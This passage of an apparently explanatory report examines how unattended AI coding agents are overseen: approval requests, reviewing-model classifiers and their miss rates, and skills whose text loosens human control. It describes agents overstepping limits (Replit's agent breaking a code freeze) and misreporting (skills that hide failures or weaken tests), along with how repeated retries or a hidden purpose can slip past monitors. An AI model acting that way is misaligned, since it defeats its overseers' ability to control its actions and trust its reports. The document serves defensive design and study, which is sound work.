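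Cloudflare offers the second option. Its Workflows service can hold a task for months without keeping the agent running, and developers can add reminders. In Cloudflare's example, a reminder goes out after four hours and a manager hears about the request after 24. For the nightly update, the reminder would arrive at 06:00 and the manager's message at 02:00 the next night. A team with overnight jobs should schedule these messages for working hours.

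Cloudflare uses replay to resume agents that work by writing short programs. When a program reaches a call that needs approval, the system stores the call with its arguments and stops. After approval, it runs the program again from the beginning, taking the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating them. It then makes the approved call and continues.

Replay prevents the program from creating the same ticket twice. But if the program looked up the latest version of a library at 02:00, a replay at 09:00 reuses the logged result, even if the publisher has since released a correction. Anything that may have changed overnight therefore needs a separate check.

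#### What to save with the request

To decide at 09:00, the developer needs to know what the agent wanted to do and what it had found. The saved request should contain:

- the skill's files, their hash and the address they came from
- the exact command that would run the script, with its directory and the credentials it would use
- the version of the library, the commit on the main branch and the tests that failed
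- a list of what the run had already finished, including any messages sent or pull requests opened.

The agent's network rules block the publisher's site, so a separate program would have to download the files. That program should only store them, without running the script or passing the instructions to the agent. After approval, the agent should use this copy, because a second download might contain different files from the ones the developer read.

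The system should ask for permission to install the skill, load its instructions, run its script and use the access token in a single request. If it asks for these four permissions one at a time, a developer might allow the installation at 09:00, go into a meeting and come back at 11:00 to find the run waiting for permission to load the instructions. A single request also helps the developer judge the skill, because it shows that the script would use the token.

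#### What to check again

Before the agent acts on the approval, the system should check whether the stored files still match the approved hash and whether the main branch has changed. A colleague who started work at 08:00 may have merged other changes to the same functions or updated the library by hand. The publisher may have released a version that no longer needs the migration. The token may have expired, and an administrator may have tightened the job's rules overnight.

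Each of these changes would either make the step unnecessary or change its effect. The developer would then have approved the step based on facts that are no longer true, so the agent should prepare a new request. At 09:00 this adds little delay, because the developer is there to answer it.

#### Resuming or starting again

The agent has little reason to hold the nightly update. It can leave out the one library that needs the skill, update the other nine and open its pull request before 03:00. If the developer approves the skill in the morning, a new run can update the remaining library. That run starts from the current main branch and looks up the library's current version, so it makes several of the checks as part of its normal work. The team loses only the few minutes that the first run spent on that library.

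Resuming makes more sense when the earlier work took a lot of computation, as in She and Wang's proof checks. Their driver stores progress in files, so a new session can continue from those files without the old conversation. This is often easier than preserving a whole paused session, and a developer can read the files to see how far the work has got.

A restart is risky if the first run has already affected something outside the machine. In OpenClaw, a one-time job may do its work but fail to deliver the result. If the owner then enables the job again, OpenClaw repeats all of the work instead of just resending the result. A job that created five tickets could create the same five again. To prevent this, the new run should get the list of finished actions from the saved request and check it before sending or creating anything.

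## A reviewing model in place of a person

A rule covers only what its author foresaw, and a request held for approval waits until someone returns. A reviewing model can judge the exact step an agent proposes at any hour. Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes all offer one, but they differ in what information they give it and how they handle uncertain cases.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

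In auto mode, Claude Code sends the riskier actions to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this check and a separate one on the agent's inputs.

The check on incoming content is a probe that scans files, web pages, command output and replies from outside tools before they reach the agent. If text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe adds a warning. The text still reaches the agent, so the protection depends on the agent heeding the warning.

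When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. It applies the owner's allow, ask and deny rules. While auto mode is on, it sets aside allow rules that would let almost any code run, such as `Bash(python*)`.
2. It lets most read-only actions and edits in the working directory go ahead without review. Changes to `.claude`, where a project keeps its skills, are an exception.
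3. It passes nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, network requests and calls to outside tools.
4. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no pass, with an instruction to lean towards blocking. If this pass flags the action, the classifier reasons about it before giving a final verdict.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md instructions and the agent's tool calls, except lookups such as file searches. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to justify a bad action, and leaves out the results of tool calls because they can contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. When the classifier received only tool calls, it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

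The drawback is that if the agent deletes a job called "abc123" that the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish a name the agent found in a listing from one it made up.

Some of the classifier's rules are absolute. For example, no message from the user can lift Anthropic's built-in rule against sending data to outsiders. The user can lift others, such as the rule against force-pushing (overwriting a shared branch's history), by naming the exact action: "force-push this branch" is enough, but "clean up the repo" is too general. Anthropic does not treat the saved prompt of a scheduled cloud task as consent to particular actions, so the task's owner can't count on the prompt to lift a block.

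A prompt can also add restrictions. If the prompt tells the agent not to push, the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. But the classifier rereads the instruction from the conversation at each check, so the restriction may be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must last all night.

#### After repeated blocks

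When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try something safer. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A `-p` run normally has no user to ask. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit, but now it only refuses the action, and the agent keeps working.

An unattended agent can therefore keep trying variations. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous variation, ten attempts would have about an 84% chance of getting one through (1 − 0.83^10). Ending the run after three blocks in a row limited this risk, but three attempts would still have about a 43% chance. The real figures are probably lower, because similar commands usually get similar verdicts.

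When the classifier returns no verdict, for instance because the server times out, Claude Code denies the action. It can stop the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published its first error rates in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5.

| Test set | Error measured | First pass alone | Both passes |
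|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted | Unwanted actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | Unwanted actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push.

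Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports newer figures. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose by clicking "yes". A developer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully.

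Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a model grader found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Developers choose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they do in each.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then improved it. The share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%, including on a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen.

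Trajectory Labs separately tested the Claude models in auto mode on 72 scenarios with planted instructions, running each ten times, and no attack succeeded. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded even with permission checks switched off. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley reports that an outside researcher got past auto mode in small trials that August, using an attack that was not in the test.

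Independent researchers measured the highest miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but left the scope or risk of the task vague. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have stopped. More than a third of the 253 actions were file edits, which the classifier never reviews. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

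These results can all be true because the tasks were so different. Ji and colleagues chose the cases in which the classifier has the least information. An owner can avoid some of these cases by naming, in the nightly prompt, the folders, branches and services that the job may change.

### Errors that nobody can correct

If the reviewing model wrongly blocks an action while a user is present, the delay is short because the user can approve the action and continue. A wrong approval is harder to undo, but the user may notice it and stop the agent. When the agent runs unattended overnight, no one is there to do either.

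Suppose an unattended job makes 200 tool calls a night, and one call in 2,000 is dangerous. At the March error rates, the classifier would wrongly block about 290 harmless calls a year and let through about six dangerous ones. Most of the wrong blocks would delay a library update by a day, but one of the missed calls might empty a database.

Wrong approvals are therefore usually the more serious error in an unattended run. An exception is a job whose failure does damage by itself. For example, the classifier blocks changes to TLS certificates by default. If it blocks a job that renews a website's certificate the night before it expires, the site could be unreachable in the morning.

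The stricter first pass missed only 6.6% of the unwanted actions, but it would wrongly block about 17 calls a night in the same job. The owner could instead write deny rules for the worst actions, which would disrupt the job much less. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes this practice at Nuro, which develops autonomous driving and runs research agents overnight. Engineers there write deny rules for commands like recursive deletes, and the classifier decides only the calls that their rules leave open.

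### Where other products send uncertain cases

Nous Research has made smart mode the default in Hermes. In this mode, a reviewing model reviews only commands that match a dangerous pattern. It approves low-risk ones for a single use, denies dangerous ones and refers uncertain ones to the user. School of DevOps' *Hermes Governance Reference* reproduces a version of the reviewer's prompt, which contains the command and the reason Hermes flagged it, but not the user's request. If the command deletes files, for example, the reviewer has no way to check whether the user asked for the deletion.

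Smart mode seems to play no part in unattended runs, because Nous Research leaves dangerous commands there to `cron_mode` and the two similar settings.

OpenClaw's auto mode runs any command on the owner's allowlist and sends most others to a reviewer. According to OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, the reviewer receives the command, its working directory, the names of its environment variables and an analysis of its structure. In the first version, the reviewer could allow a single low-risk command or leave the decision to a person. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes a reviewer that can also allow medium-risk commands, or deny a command and give the agent a reason.

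Codex's version is called Auto-review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second Codex agent judges requests to go beyond the sandbox. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, this agent can read the first agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, and can look up missing facts. So it has a better chance of finding out where "abc123" came from, but planted instructions can also reach it.

| Product | When a person becomes involved | If nobody can answer |
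|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Three blocks in a row, or 20 in total | The action does not run, and the agent continues |
| Hermes | The reviewer is uncertain or unavailable | The prompt expires and Hermes denies the command |
| OpenClaw | The reviewer is uncertain or fails, or denies three times in a row | A scheduled job's request waits if an approval screen is connected, and otherwise OpenClaw denies it |
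| Codex | Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews | The turn ends |

If a reviewing model refers a doubtful case to a person who is absent, the product must still allow the step, refuse it, stop or wait. None of the four products allows the step by default. But the reviewer only has an effect if it is switched on. By default, OpenClaw runs local Codex sessions with full access and no prompts, because there may be nobody to answer them. Auto mode replaces this with reviewed requests.

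Agents rarely have to stop and ask the user, but the chance of a stop adds up over a long job. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 720 went to review, and the reviewer denied seven. After those denials, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At that rate, about 38% of jobs as long as an average proof check by She and Wang's agents (1,600 actions) would stop at least once.

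### What the reviewer judges about a skill

A reviewer could read a skill's text at installation, judge each command that the skill leads to, or do both.

**Claude Code**'s classifier reviews commands and receives a skill's text only in some cases. If the agent writes a new SKILL.md into the project's skill folder, the text is part of the tool call, so the classifier can read it. If the agent downloads the folder with a shell command, the classifier receives only the command. When the agent later opens SKILL.md as a file, the probe scans the contents, but the classifier does not receive them.

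Scripts have the same problem. Anthropic states that if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. But the contents of a script that came with the skill never appeared in a tool call, so the classifier may receive only the script's name and arguments.

**Hermes** uses a scanner called Skills Guard to check a skill's text before installation for suspicious patterns, such as attempts to read secrets from the environment. The reviewing model checks only the dangerous commands that come up later, in sessions where smart mode applies.

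OpenClaw's reviewer judges commands, but the packet it receives does not include the skill's instructions. An optional setting treats programs used by known skills as allowlisted on connected machines, so the reviewer may never see commands that run them.

Codex's reviewer checks requests to leave the sandbox, so it does not review a skill whose work stays inside it. When checking a request, the reviewer may find the skill's text in the transcript or look it up.

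In the nightly update, Claude Code's classifier would probably block the publisher's script, because its default rules cover running downloaded code. If a colleague had committed the same script to the repository, the classifier would be more likely to allow it, since it trusts the working directory. It could also miss a skill that has no scripts but tells the agent to weaken a failing test, because the agent can do that by editing a file and the classifier does not review ordinary edits.

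A review of the skill's text at installation might catch that instruction, but it could not show which packages the skill will fetch in three months or what access token the job will have by then. An unattended job that may load new skills needs both a review at installation and a check at run time.

### Does a model's verdict count as approval?

Some developers already use "approver" or "reviewer" for software as well as people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tool Approval* explains that an "approver" in Inspect, the institute's framework for testing models, can be a person or a program that uses a model's assessment. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes the reviewer but not the sandbox's limits.

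There is a good case for using a reviewing model in place of a person. The model judges the particular step, which someone writing a rule in advance cannot do, and it does not get tired. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Trębacz and colleagues add that an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer has no task to finish. The reviewer is also available at night, though a review occasionally fails.

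The main objection is that a model has no authority over the team's code or credentials. A developer who approves a deletion accepts the risk for the team and can explain the decision later, but a model can do neither. Supporters can reply that the owner delegated the decision by turning the reviewer on, much as a manager lets an assistant approve small expenses.

That reply works only for actions the owner's decision covers. When Claude Code's classifier evaluates a force-push, it checks for evidence that the user agreed to one, so it is interpreting consent that a person gave earlier. Nobody on the team has consented to the unknown migration skill. If the classifier allows the script, it has predicted that running it is acceptable, but no one has decided to trust the publisher. It seems more accurate to call this a risk check than an approval.

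Another objection is that the reviewer may share the agent's mistakes. OpenClaw uses the agent's own model as the reviewer unless the owner chooses another. If that model mistakes a shared database for a test copy, it may repeat the mistake when it reviews the command to delete the database. Anthropic's 17% figure includes some shared mistakes, because agents had actually attempted those 52 actions, but a newer agent may make different ones.

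Owners can reduce this risk by choosing a different model as the reviewer, which both OpenClaw and Claude Code allow. Withholding the agent's explanations also helps, since a mistaken explanation can mislead a person as easily as a model. But neither measure is reliable against an agent that hides its purpose. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless, and they do not present Auto-review as protection against that.

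Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. For the nightly update, the team could let the classifier judge routine commands and keep the hook that blocks unapproved skills. If the log records that a model allowed a command, it should also record which rules the model was using and who turned it on, because that person is responsible for the result.

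## Whether a skill can grant its own permission

A team can control its nightly agent with rules, a fixed set of skills or a reviewing model. But when the agent loads a skill, it follows instructions that someone else may have written, and these may include one to go ahead without asking. A developer at the keyboard might notice that an expected question never came. In an unattended run nobody is watching, and the next morning it is hard to tell whether the agent skipped a question or had no reason to ask one.

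### Controls that text can and cannot remove

Software outside the model enforces some controls. If the sandbox blocks the publisher's site, text in a skill can't unblock it. Nor can that text override a deny rule in Claude Code, because the program enforces its rules regardless of what the model has read.

Other controls are only instructions to the agent. The prompt for the nightly update includes an instruction to list the agent's refusals in the pull request, but no program checks that the agent does this. If a skill contains an instruction to leave routine problems out of pull requests, the agent has two conflicting instructions and may follow either. The code freeze that Replit's agent broke was also only an instruction.

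Sanko and Tian (2026) draw the same distinction in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*. They say a skill can remove a control that exists only as text, but it can also guide an agent around one that software enforces. Many programs have options that switch off their own checks. Git, for example, can run a project's tests before each commit, but whoever makes the commit, including an agent, can skip them. The team can solve this by running the tests again on the code host after the agent pushes, provided the agent can't edit the test configuration.

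Enforcement in software has gaps too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, retested 89 confirmed weaknesses in skill-based agents under strict non-interactive settings, and 58 did not recur. Strict settings are therefore worth having, but a team should still limit the credentials and network access of jobs that run under them.

### How many skills contain such instructions

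Sanko and Tian searched 1.53 million English skills from public GitHub repositories for instructions that affect human control over an agent. They call an instruction "loosening" if it reduces that control and "tightening" if it preserves or adds to it.

A keyword search cannot separate the two. The same phrase loosens oversight as a step in a workflow and tightens it in a list of things the agent must never do. So the researchers worked in stages:

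1. They split each skill into sentences, bullet points, table cells and lines of code, and used 36 search patterns to pick out 1.37 million passages that might concern oversight.
2. They wrote definitions for labelling the passages. A passage counts as an oversight instruction only if it tells the agent something about human control, as opposed to merely describing a feature.
3. Sanko labelled or reviewed 2,097 passages. An AI model independently labelled 1,000 of them, and Sanko settled every disagreement.
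4. They trained a detector on the labelled passages, apart from 400 that they kept for testing, and ran it on all 1.37 million.

The detector labeled 80% of the 400 test passages correctly. It found 61% of the loosening instructions, and 70% of the passages it marked as loosening were marked correctly.

The detector flagged at least one loosening instruction in about 5.8% of the skills, or 88,000, and at least one tightening instruction in 16.9%. A team that picked 12 skills at random would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one with a loosening instruction (1 − 0.942^12). Teams don't pick at random, but even a modest collection could easily include one.

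The true share is probably higher. Sanko and Tian read a small random sample more closely and estimate that their search patterns find only 32% of loosening instructions, though the figure could be from 14% to 75%. The patterns seem to miss even more of the tightening instructions.

The hand-labelled sample shows what the instructions concern:

| Subject of the instruction | Share of loosening instructions | Share of tightening instructions |
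|---|---|---|
| Options that suppress a program's prompts or checks | 33.9% | 2.4% |
| Asking for confirmation | 27.4% | 46.3% |
| Stopping or continuing | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| Safeguards such as tests | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| Automatic actions | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Telling the user what happened | 4.5% | 11.3% |
| Actions with serious consequences | 3.0% | 20.2% |
| Treating use of the skill as approval | 1.5% | 0.0% |
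| Taking precedence over other instructions | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Most instructions that loosen permissions are not malicious. Skill authors typically wanted a package to install or a series of tests to finish without interruption. Few skills literally approve themselves by treating their own use as the user's consent.

#### What the figures mean for an unattended job

In the hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of loosening instructions apply unconditionally. The rest apply only under conditions such as automated testing or the user having authorised the step. These conditions may not protect a nightly job, because automated testing is often unattended too. An author who lets the agent skip prompts during testing is presumably thinking of a disposable test machine, but the nightly agent may hold a token for the company's private packages.

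Tightening instructions have the opposite problem. Almost half of them concern confirmation, which an agent cannot get if no request can reach a person. The agent might stop, end with a question that nobody reads until later, or go ahead anyway. A team that relies on such an instruction should make it a software rule. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode, for example, turns an ask rule into a refusal.

Loosening instructions are also more common in skills that can do more on a machine. Among skills with the same amount of text about oversight, those that run shell code, install packages or use administrator rights have 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing one. They are no more likely to contain a tightening instruction to offset it. Skills that write to version control, however, have about twice the odds of containing a tightening instruction.

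In the most widely copied passages, unlike the rest, the largest category of loosening instructions (22.6%) concerns acting without telling the user. This is especially awkward for the owner of an unattended job, who depends on the agent's report to find out what happened.

Teams that adapt someone else's skill usually inherit its instructions on oversight. About 93% of edited copies leave those instructions unchanged, and only 960 distinct wordings account for half of all occurrences of instructions that loosen oversight. A team copying a skill could add a condition, such as limiting an instruction to test machines.

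Sanko and Tian measured the text of skills and did not test how agents respond to it. An agent may ignore an instruction that loosens approval requirements, or the software may refuse the step anyway, so the 5.8% figure does not estimate how often agents skip an approval.

### Why scanners find so few of them

A team can run a security scanner to look for these instructions before a skill enters an unattended job. Sanko and Tian tried two open-source scanners, Cisco's skill-scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, on their 400 test passages, 61 of which were loosening instructions. Both scanners can use fixed rules alone or add a language model, which was GPT-5.4 in these tests.

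| Method | Loosening instructions found (recall) | Flags that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, rules only | 2% | 14% |
| Cisco with GPT-5.4 | 15% | 39% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 21% | 21% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 46% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 with Sanko and Tian's definitions | 61% | 71% |

The best scanner configuration found about 28 of the 61 instructions (46%), but it raised roughly 100 flags in total. Nearly a quarter of those flags were on tightening instructions, so a team that removed everything the scanner flagged would also delete some of its own safeguards. The percentages are imprecise because there were only 61 instructions to find, and the 46% could plausibly be anything from 34% to 58%.

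The scanners look for attacks, and an instruction that loosens oversight usually contains none. GPT-5.4 did much better when the researchers asked it about oversight. The comparison favours it somewhat, because its prompt contained the definitions the researchers used to label the passages. Still, developers could add a question about oversight to their scanners without changing the model.

Someone then has to decide whether a flagged instruction is acceptable for a particular job. Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026), in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, treat installing a skill as an authorisation that lasts until the user removes the skill. Much of that authorisation is written in ordinary language, so the same skill may lead to different actions on different days. One of their teaching examples is a skill that reduces confirmations during routine maintenance.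 Its script is harmless, but its instructions let the agent decide which further actions are related to the task and need no confirmation. They recommend listing every action the agent may take without asking.

Wen and colleagues taught the exercise to two cybersecurity classes and found that students needed guidance to look beyond the code. Afterwards, the 11 students who answered the survey reported more confidence and wrote more about the authority a skill carries. The survey was too small to show that they would make better decisions, but the exercise suggests that teams with unattended jobs would benefit from reading a skill's instructions and settings as carefully as its script.

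### What a declared tool list does in Claude Code

Besides instructions, a skill may include an experimental metadata field, `allowed-tools`, which lists tools in a form that software can act on directly. The software developer Willison (2025) called the skill format's specification "quite heavily under-specified" when it came out. The same skill might therefore grant permission in one product but not in another.

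Anthropic states that in Claude Code the list pre-approves the tools it names and does not restrict the others. If a skill lists only the file-reading tool, the agent can still run any shell command that the session's other rules permit, though a reviewer may read the list as ruling out shell commands.

The effect in an unattended run depends on the configuration:

- **Manual mode and `dontAsk`:** Claude Code normally refuses a call that needs approval when nobody can give it. If the skill has pre-approved the tool, the call can go ahead, so here the skill really does grant permission.
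- **`bypassPermissions`:** The list makes little difference, because Anthropic has this mode approve nearly all calls anyway.
- **Managed rules only:** If an organisation has turned on `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, Claude Code ignores the skill's list.

Deny rules still override the list, as they do any other pre-approval.

Anthropic previously documented that the field did not apply to jobs that developers start through the Agent SDK, its toolkit for running Claude's agent from other programs. The field now works in SDK sessions for project and personal skills, while skills from a user's claude.ai account follow separate rules. A team that set up its job under the old rule may have skills whose previously ignored lists now grant permission.

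An update can also extend a skill's `allowed-tools` list. Suppose the team has approved `dependency-update` by name, and the publisher's next version adds the shell tool to the list. The name still matches, so the nightly job gains permission to run shell commands even though no one on the team wrote a rule allowing it. The hook that compares the skill's hash would detect the change, because the list is part of SKILL.md.

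Developers using the Agent SDK can also pass it a list of the skills the model may load. Claude Code hides the others from the model and rejects attempts to load them through the Skill tool. The unlisted skills' files stay on disk, where the agent can still read them or run their scripts. A prompt can also still call an unlisted skill by name, so the owner should check the saved prompt. For a `-p` run in a repository the owner did not write, the `--bare` option stops Claude Code from reading the project's skills.

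### Permission that depends on verification

A skill's author writes the `allowed-tools` list, and Claude Code does not require anyone to confirm separately that the list is reasonable. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes that a skill's declaration should grant no permissions until someone else has vouched for it. A signature shows who endorsed a skill but does not establish that the skill behaves as its author claims. Without a way to check those claims, the software has to ask a person before every irreversible action, and Metere argues that people who get so many prompts end up approving them automatically.

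In this scheme, each skill comes with a list of the actions it needs, such as contacting a particular server, deleting files in a certain folder or making a payment. Each skill also has one of four verification levels. The operator, or someone the operator has authorised, sets the level before the run begins.

| Level | What it requires | Irreversible actions on the skill's list |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing, as this is the default | Need approval every time |
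| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and attests that it stays within its list | Pass without a prompt, and the software records them |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to take destructive actions | As for "declared", and the software keeps checking its records against what changed |
| Formal | A machine-checked proof shows that the skill stays within its list | As for "tested" |

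At the "declared" level and above, listed actions therefore pass without a prompt. Reversible actions need no prompt at any level, because the software holds each change in a form it can undo. Metere described the "formal" level as aspirational in May 2026.

Neither the skill nor the agent can raise the level during a session. If the agent tries to edit a loaded skill, the attempt counts as an irreversible action that needs approval, and the edited version needs new verification before the next session.

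Metere is less clear about actions that are missing from the list. In one passage the software refuses them, and in another it sends them to an approver. If the approver is a person who does not answer, the request times out and the software denies it, so in an unattended run the action is refused either way. But the operator can let a written policy act as the approver. An unverified skill could then take an irreversible action overnight, even though Metere calls this step "human-in-the-loop".

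#### The migration skill under this scheme

The publisher's skill could not join the nightly update at 02:00, because the software fixes which skills are loaded at the start and accepts only those with a trusted signature. If a developer added it the next day as "unverified", its script would probably need approval every night, since the software cannot undo what a separate program does. The developer could instead read the skill, confirm that it only changes the project's files and contacts the team's package registry, and have an authorised signer mark it as "declared". The job could then run it unattended.

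At that level, the signer's judgment replaces the nightly prompt. This is still advance approval, but it applies to a skill someone has examined and to a specific list of actions. Claude Code's `allowed-tools` field provides such a list but doesn't require anyone to have examined the skill.

#### Has anyone tested it?

Metere tested the software's record-keeping, but not whether the levels safely reduce the number of prompts. The main test was 27,000 simulated runs of the check that compares approved actions with actual changes. The check raised no false alarms and caught every fault Metere deliberately introduced, such as an unapproved change. The simulated approver allowed every irreversible action, so these runs could not show which actions are safe to allow without a prompt.

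A second test used 9,724 messages from ten families of language models, about half of them intended as attacks. The open-source version of the software stopped 76.3% of the intended attacks and no legitimate messages. According to Metere, the intended attacks it missed contained no real fault to detect. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the software. Neither test measured how often a signer would vouch for a bad skill.

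The check also compares only the type of action and its target. If the agent has permission to write to a file and writes something harmful there, the records still match. An instruction to leave failed updates out of the morning report would also pass, because the agent can follow it without taking any action outside the skill's list. The signer would have to find that instruction by reading the skill.

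## Whether unattended running is displacing confirmation

The substitutes for a prompt, such as a signer's approval, a list of hashes or a reviewing model, also work when somebody is at the keyboard. A team that sets them up for the night may therefore keep them on during the day. If many teams and product developers do the same, interactive confirmation could disappear even from sessions where a person could have answered. The argument that this is happening has four steps:

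1. More of the work that agents do runs unattended.
2. A prompt costs a few seconds when someone is present, but may cost the whole run when nobody is.
3. Developers therefore build ways for agents to proceed without prompts.
4. These ways then become normal in attended sessions too.

Some direct evidence supports each step, but the causal links between the steps are mostly inferred, because developers who remove a confirmation prompt usually give several reasons or none.

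### How much work runs unattended

At Adobe, the team responsible for pricing and promotional pages in more than 90 countries has agents build and check the pages in a loop, and its engineers receive finished pull requests. Nuro's research agents run overnight. Anthropic published both examples to promote auto mode, so they are evidence that such work exists, but not of how common it is. The usage figures in the same announcement cover prompts and settings, not the share of runs that are unattended or how long runs last.

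Release notes offer indirect evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic refined a retry mode in which unattended runs wait for a usage limit to reset, and added a banner that shows owners why a scheduled run did not start. Companies presumably add such features because some customers need them, but the features are weak evidence of how many do.

Even a measured increase in unattended running would not show whether it causes the removal of confirmation prompts or results from it. Anthropic says auto mode lets Claude work alone for longer stretches, so removing prompts may also lead to more unattended running.

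### What a prompt costs

By default, Claude Code originally asked before every file write and shell command. The drawback is that "you can't kick off a large task and walk away", according to Anthropic's post introducing auto mode, *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

A developer who answers 40 prompts in a day and takes ten seconds on each would spend less than seven minutes on them. If a prompt appears at 02:00 and the developer answers it at 09:00, the agent waits seven hours, about 2,500 times as long as for a daytime prompt. Such waits would be frequent, since a 2% chance of a prompt at each step would interrupt about 45% of 30-step jobs.

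The ten seconds leave out the interruption to the developer's work. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that one task, such as restructuring an application's login code, can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code, each pulling the developer away from something else. Daytime prompts therefore disrupt work more than the argument assumes, though still far less than a lost night does.

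The night's work is lost only if the system waits for approval or stops. If it refuses the step and continues, the nightly update misses one library out of ten. Anthropic designed auto mode to continue after a refusal because ending a long session over every wrongly blocked command would make the product hard to use. Developers who want agents to run all night can therefore eliminate the confirmation prompt by refusing more steps instead of allowing more, which carries very different risks.

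### Prompts removed so that runs could continue

Two changes to Claude Code fit the third step closely. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic changed how the desktop app and the code editor VS Code handle dangerous deletions in `bypassPermissions` mode. Claude Code now refuses the command immediately and suggests a rewrite instead of showing a prompt, "so unattended sessions keep going". Developers are often present when they use these two programs, but they can no longer allow the deletion at a prompt.

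The other change removed a prompt that Anthropic had added on 3 November, which asked the user before a web or shell call sent their account email address to the network. On 9 November, Anthropic replaced the prompt with a refusal that applies only to shell commands that contain the address and also name a User-Agent (the label a program uses to identify itself to a website). Anthropic said it did this so that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop at the prompt.

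The release notes do not limit this change to scheduled runs, so a developer at the keyboard presumably no longer sees the prompt either. This is the clearest case of a prompt being removed from attended sessions partly because it held up unattended ones, but it is a small case, and scheduled runs were only half the reason for the change.

Developers can limit such a change to the runs that need it. Since 6 October, scheduled tasks in Claude Code have been able to publish a new artifact (a page that Claude creates) without approval if only the owner can see it. Artifacts that request connectors or other access still need approval.

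### How auto mode became the starting mode

The fourth step depends largely on defaults, because many people never change them. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as an option for some customers. Six months later it was the default mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in general.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode becomes available as a research preview on the Team plan |
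| 10 July | All users can choose it |
| 14 August | New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in it |
| 25 September | Interactive sessions that run through other companies' cloud services, or with telemetry off, start in it |
| 28 September | Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in it on every plan and provider |
| 29 September | Some non-interactive runs start in it |
| 16 October | Those non-interactive runs go back to Manual mode |

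Users who had already chosen another default usually keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data, still start in Manual mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week.

The order of these changes does not fit the displacement argument well. If a practice had spread from unattended runs to attended ones, the non-interactive runs should have changed first. Instead, they changed after the interactive sessions, only in some configurations, and changed back after 17 days.

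But an interactive session can also run unattended. A developer can start a large task in the terminal, watch for five minutes and leave for lunch. Anthropic gave this kind of use as a reason for auto mode in March. The change in default may therefore serve sessions that people stop watching partway through, which a count of scheduled jobs would miss.

Claude Code also encourages users to move away from permission prompts. Its prompt for a shell command includes the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and changes the mode for the session. Users who approve a plan can choose to have it carried out in auto mode.

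The new default also affects other confirmations. Claude Code used to ask before turning on a mod (the kind of extension that can answer permission requests) that the agent had written. Since 9 November, it turns such mods on without asking in auto mode and `bypassPermissions` mode, and does not load them in `dontAsk` mode, the strictest unattended mode. A developer who accepts the default is therefore no longer asked about these mods.

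### How OpenClaw stopped asking about skill changes

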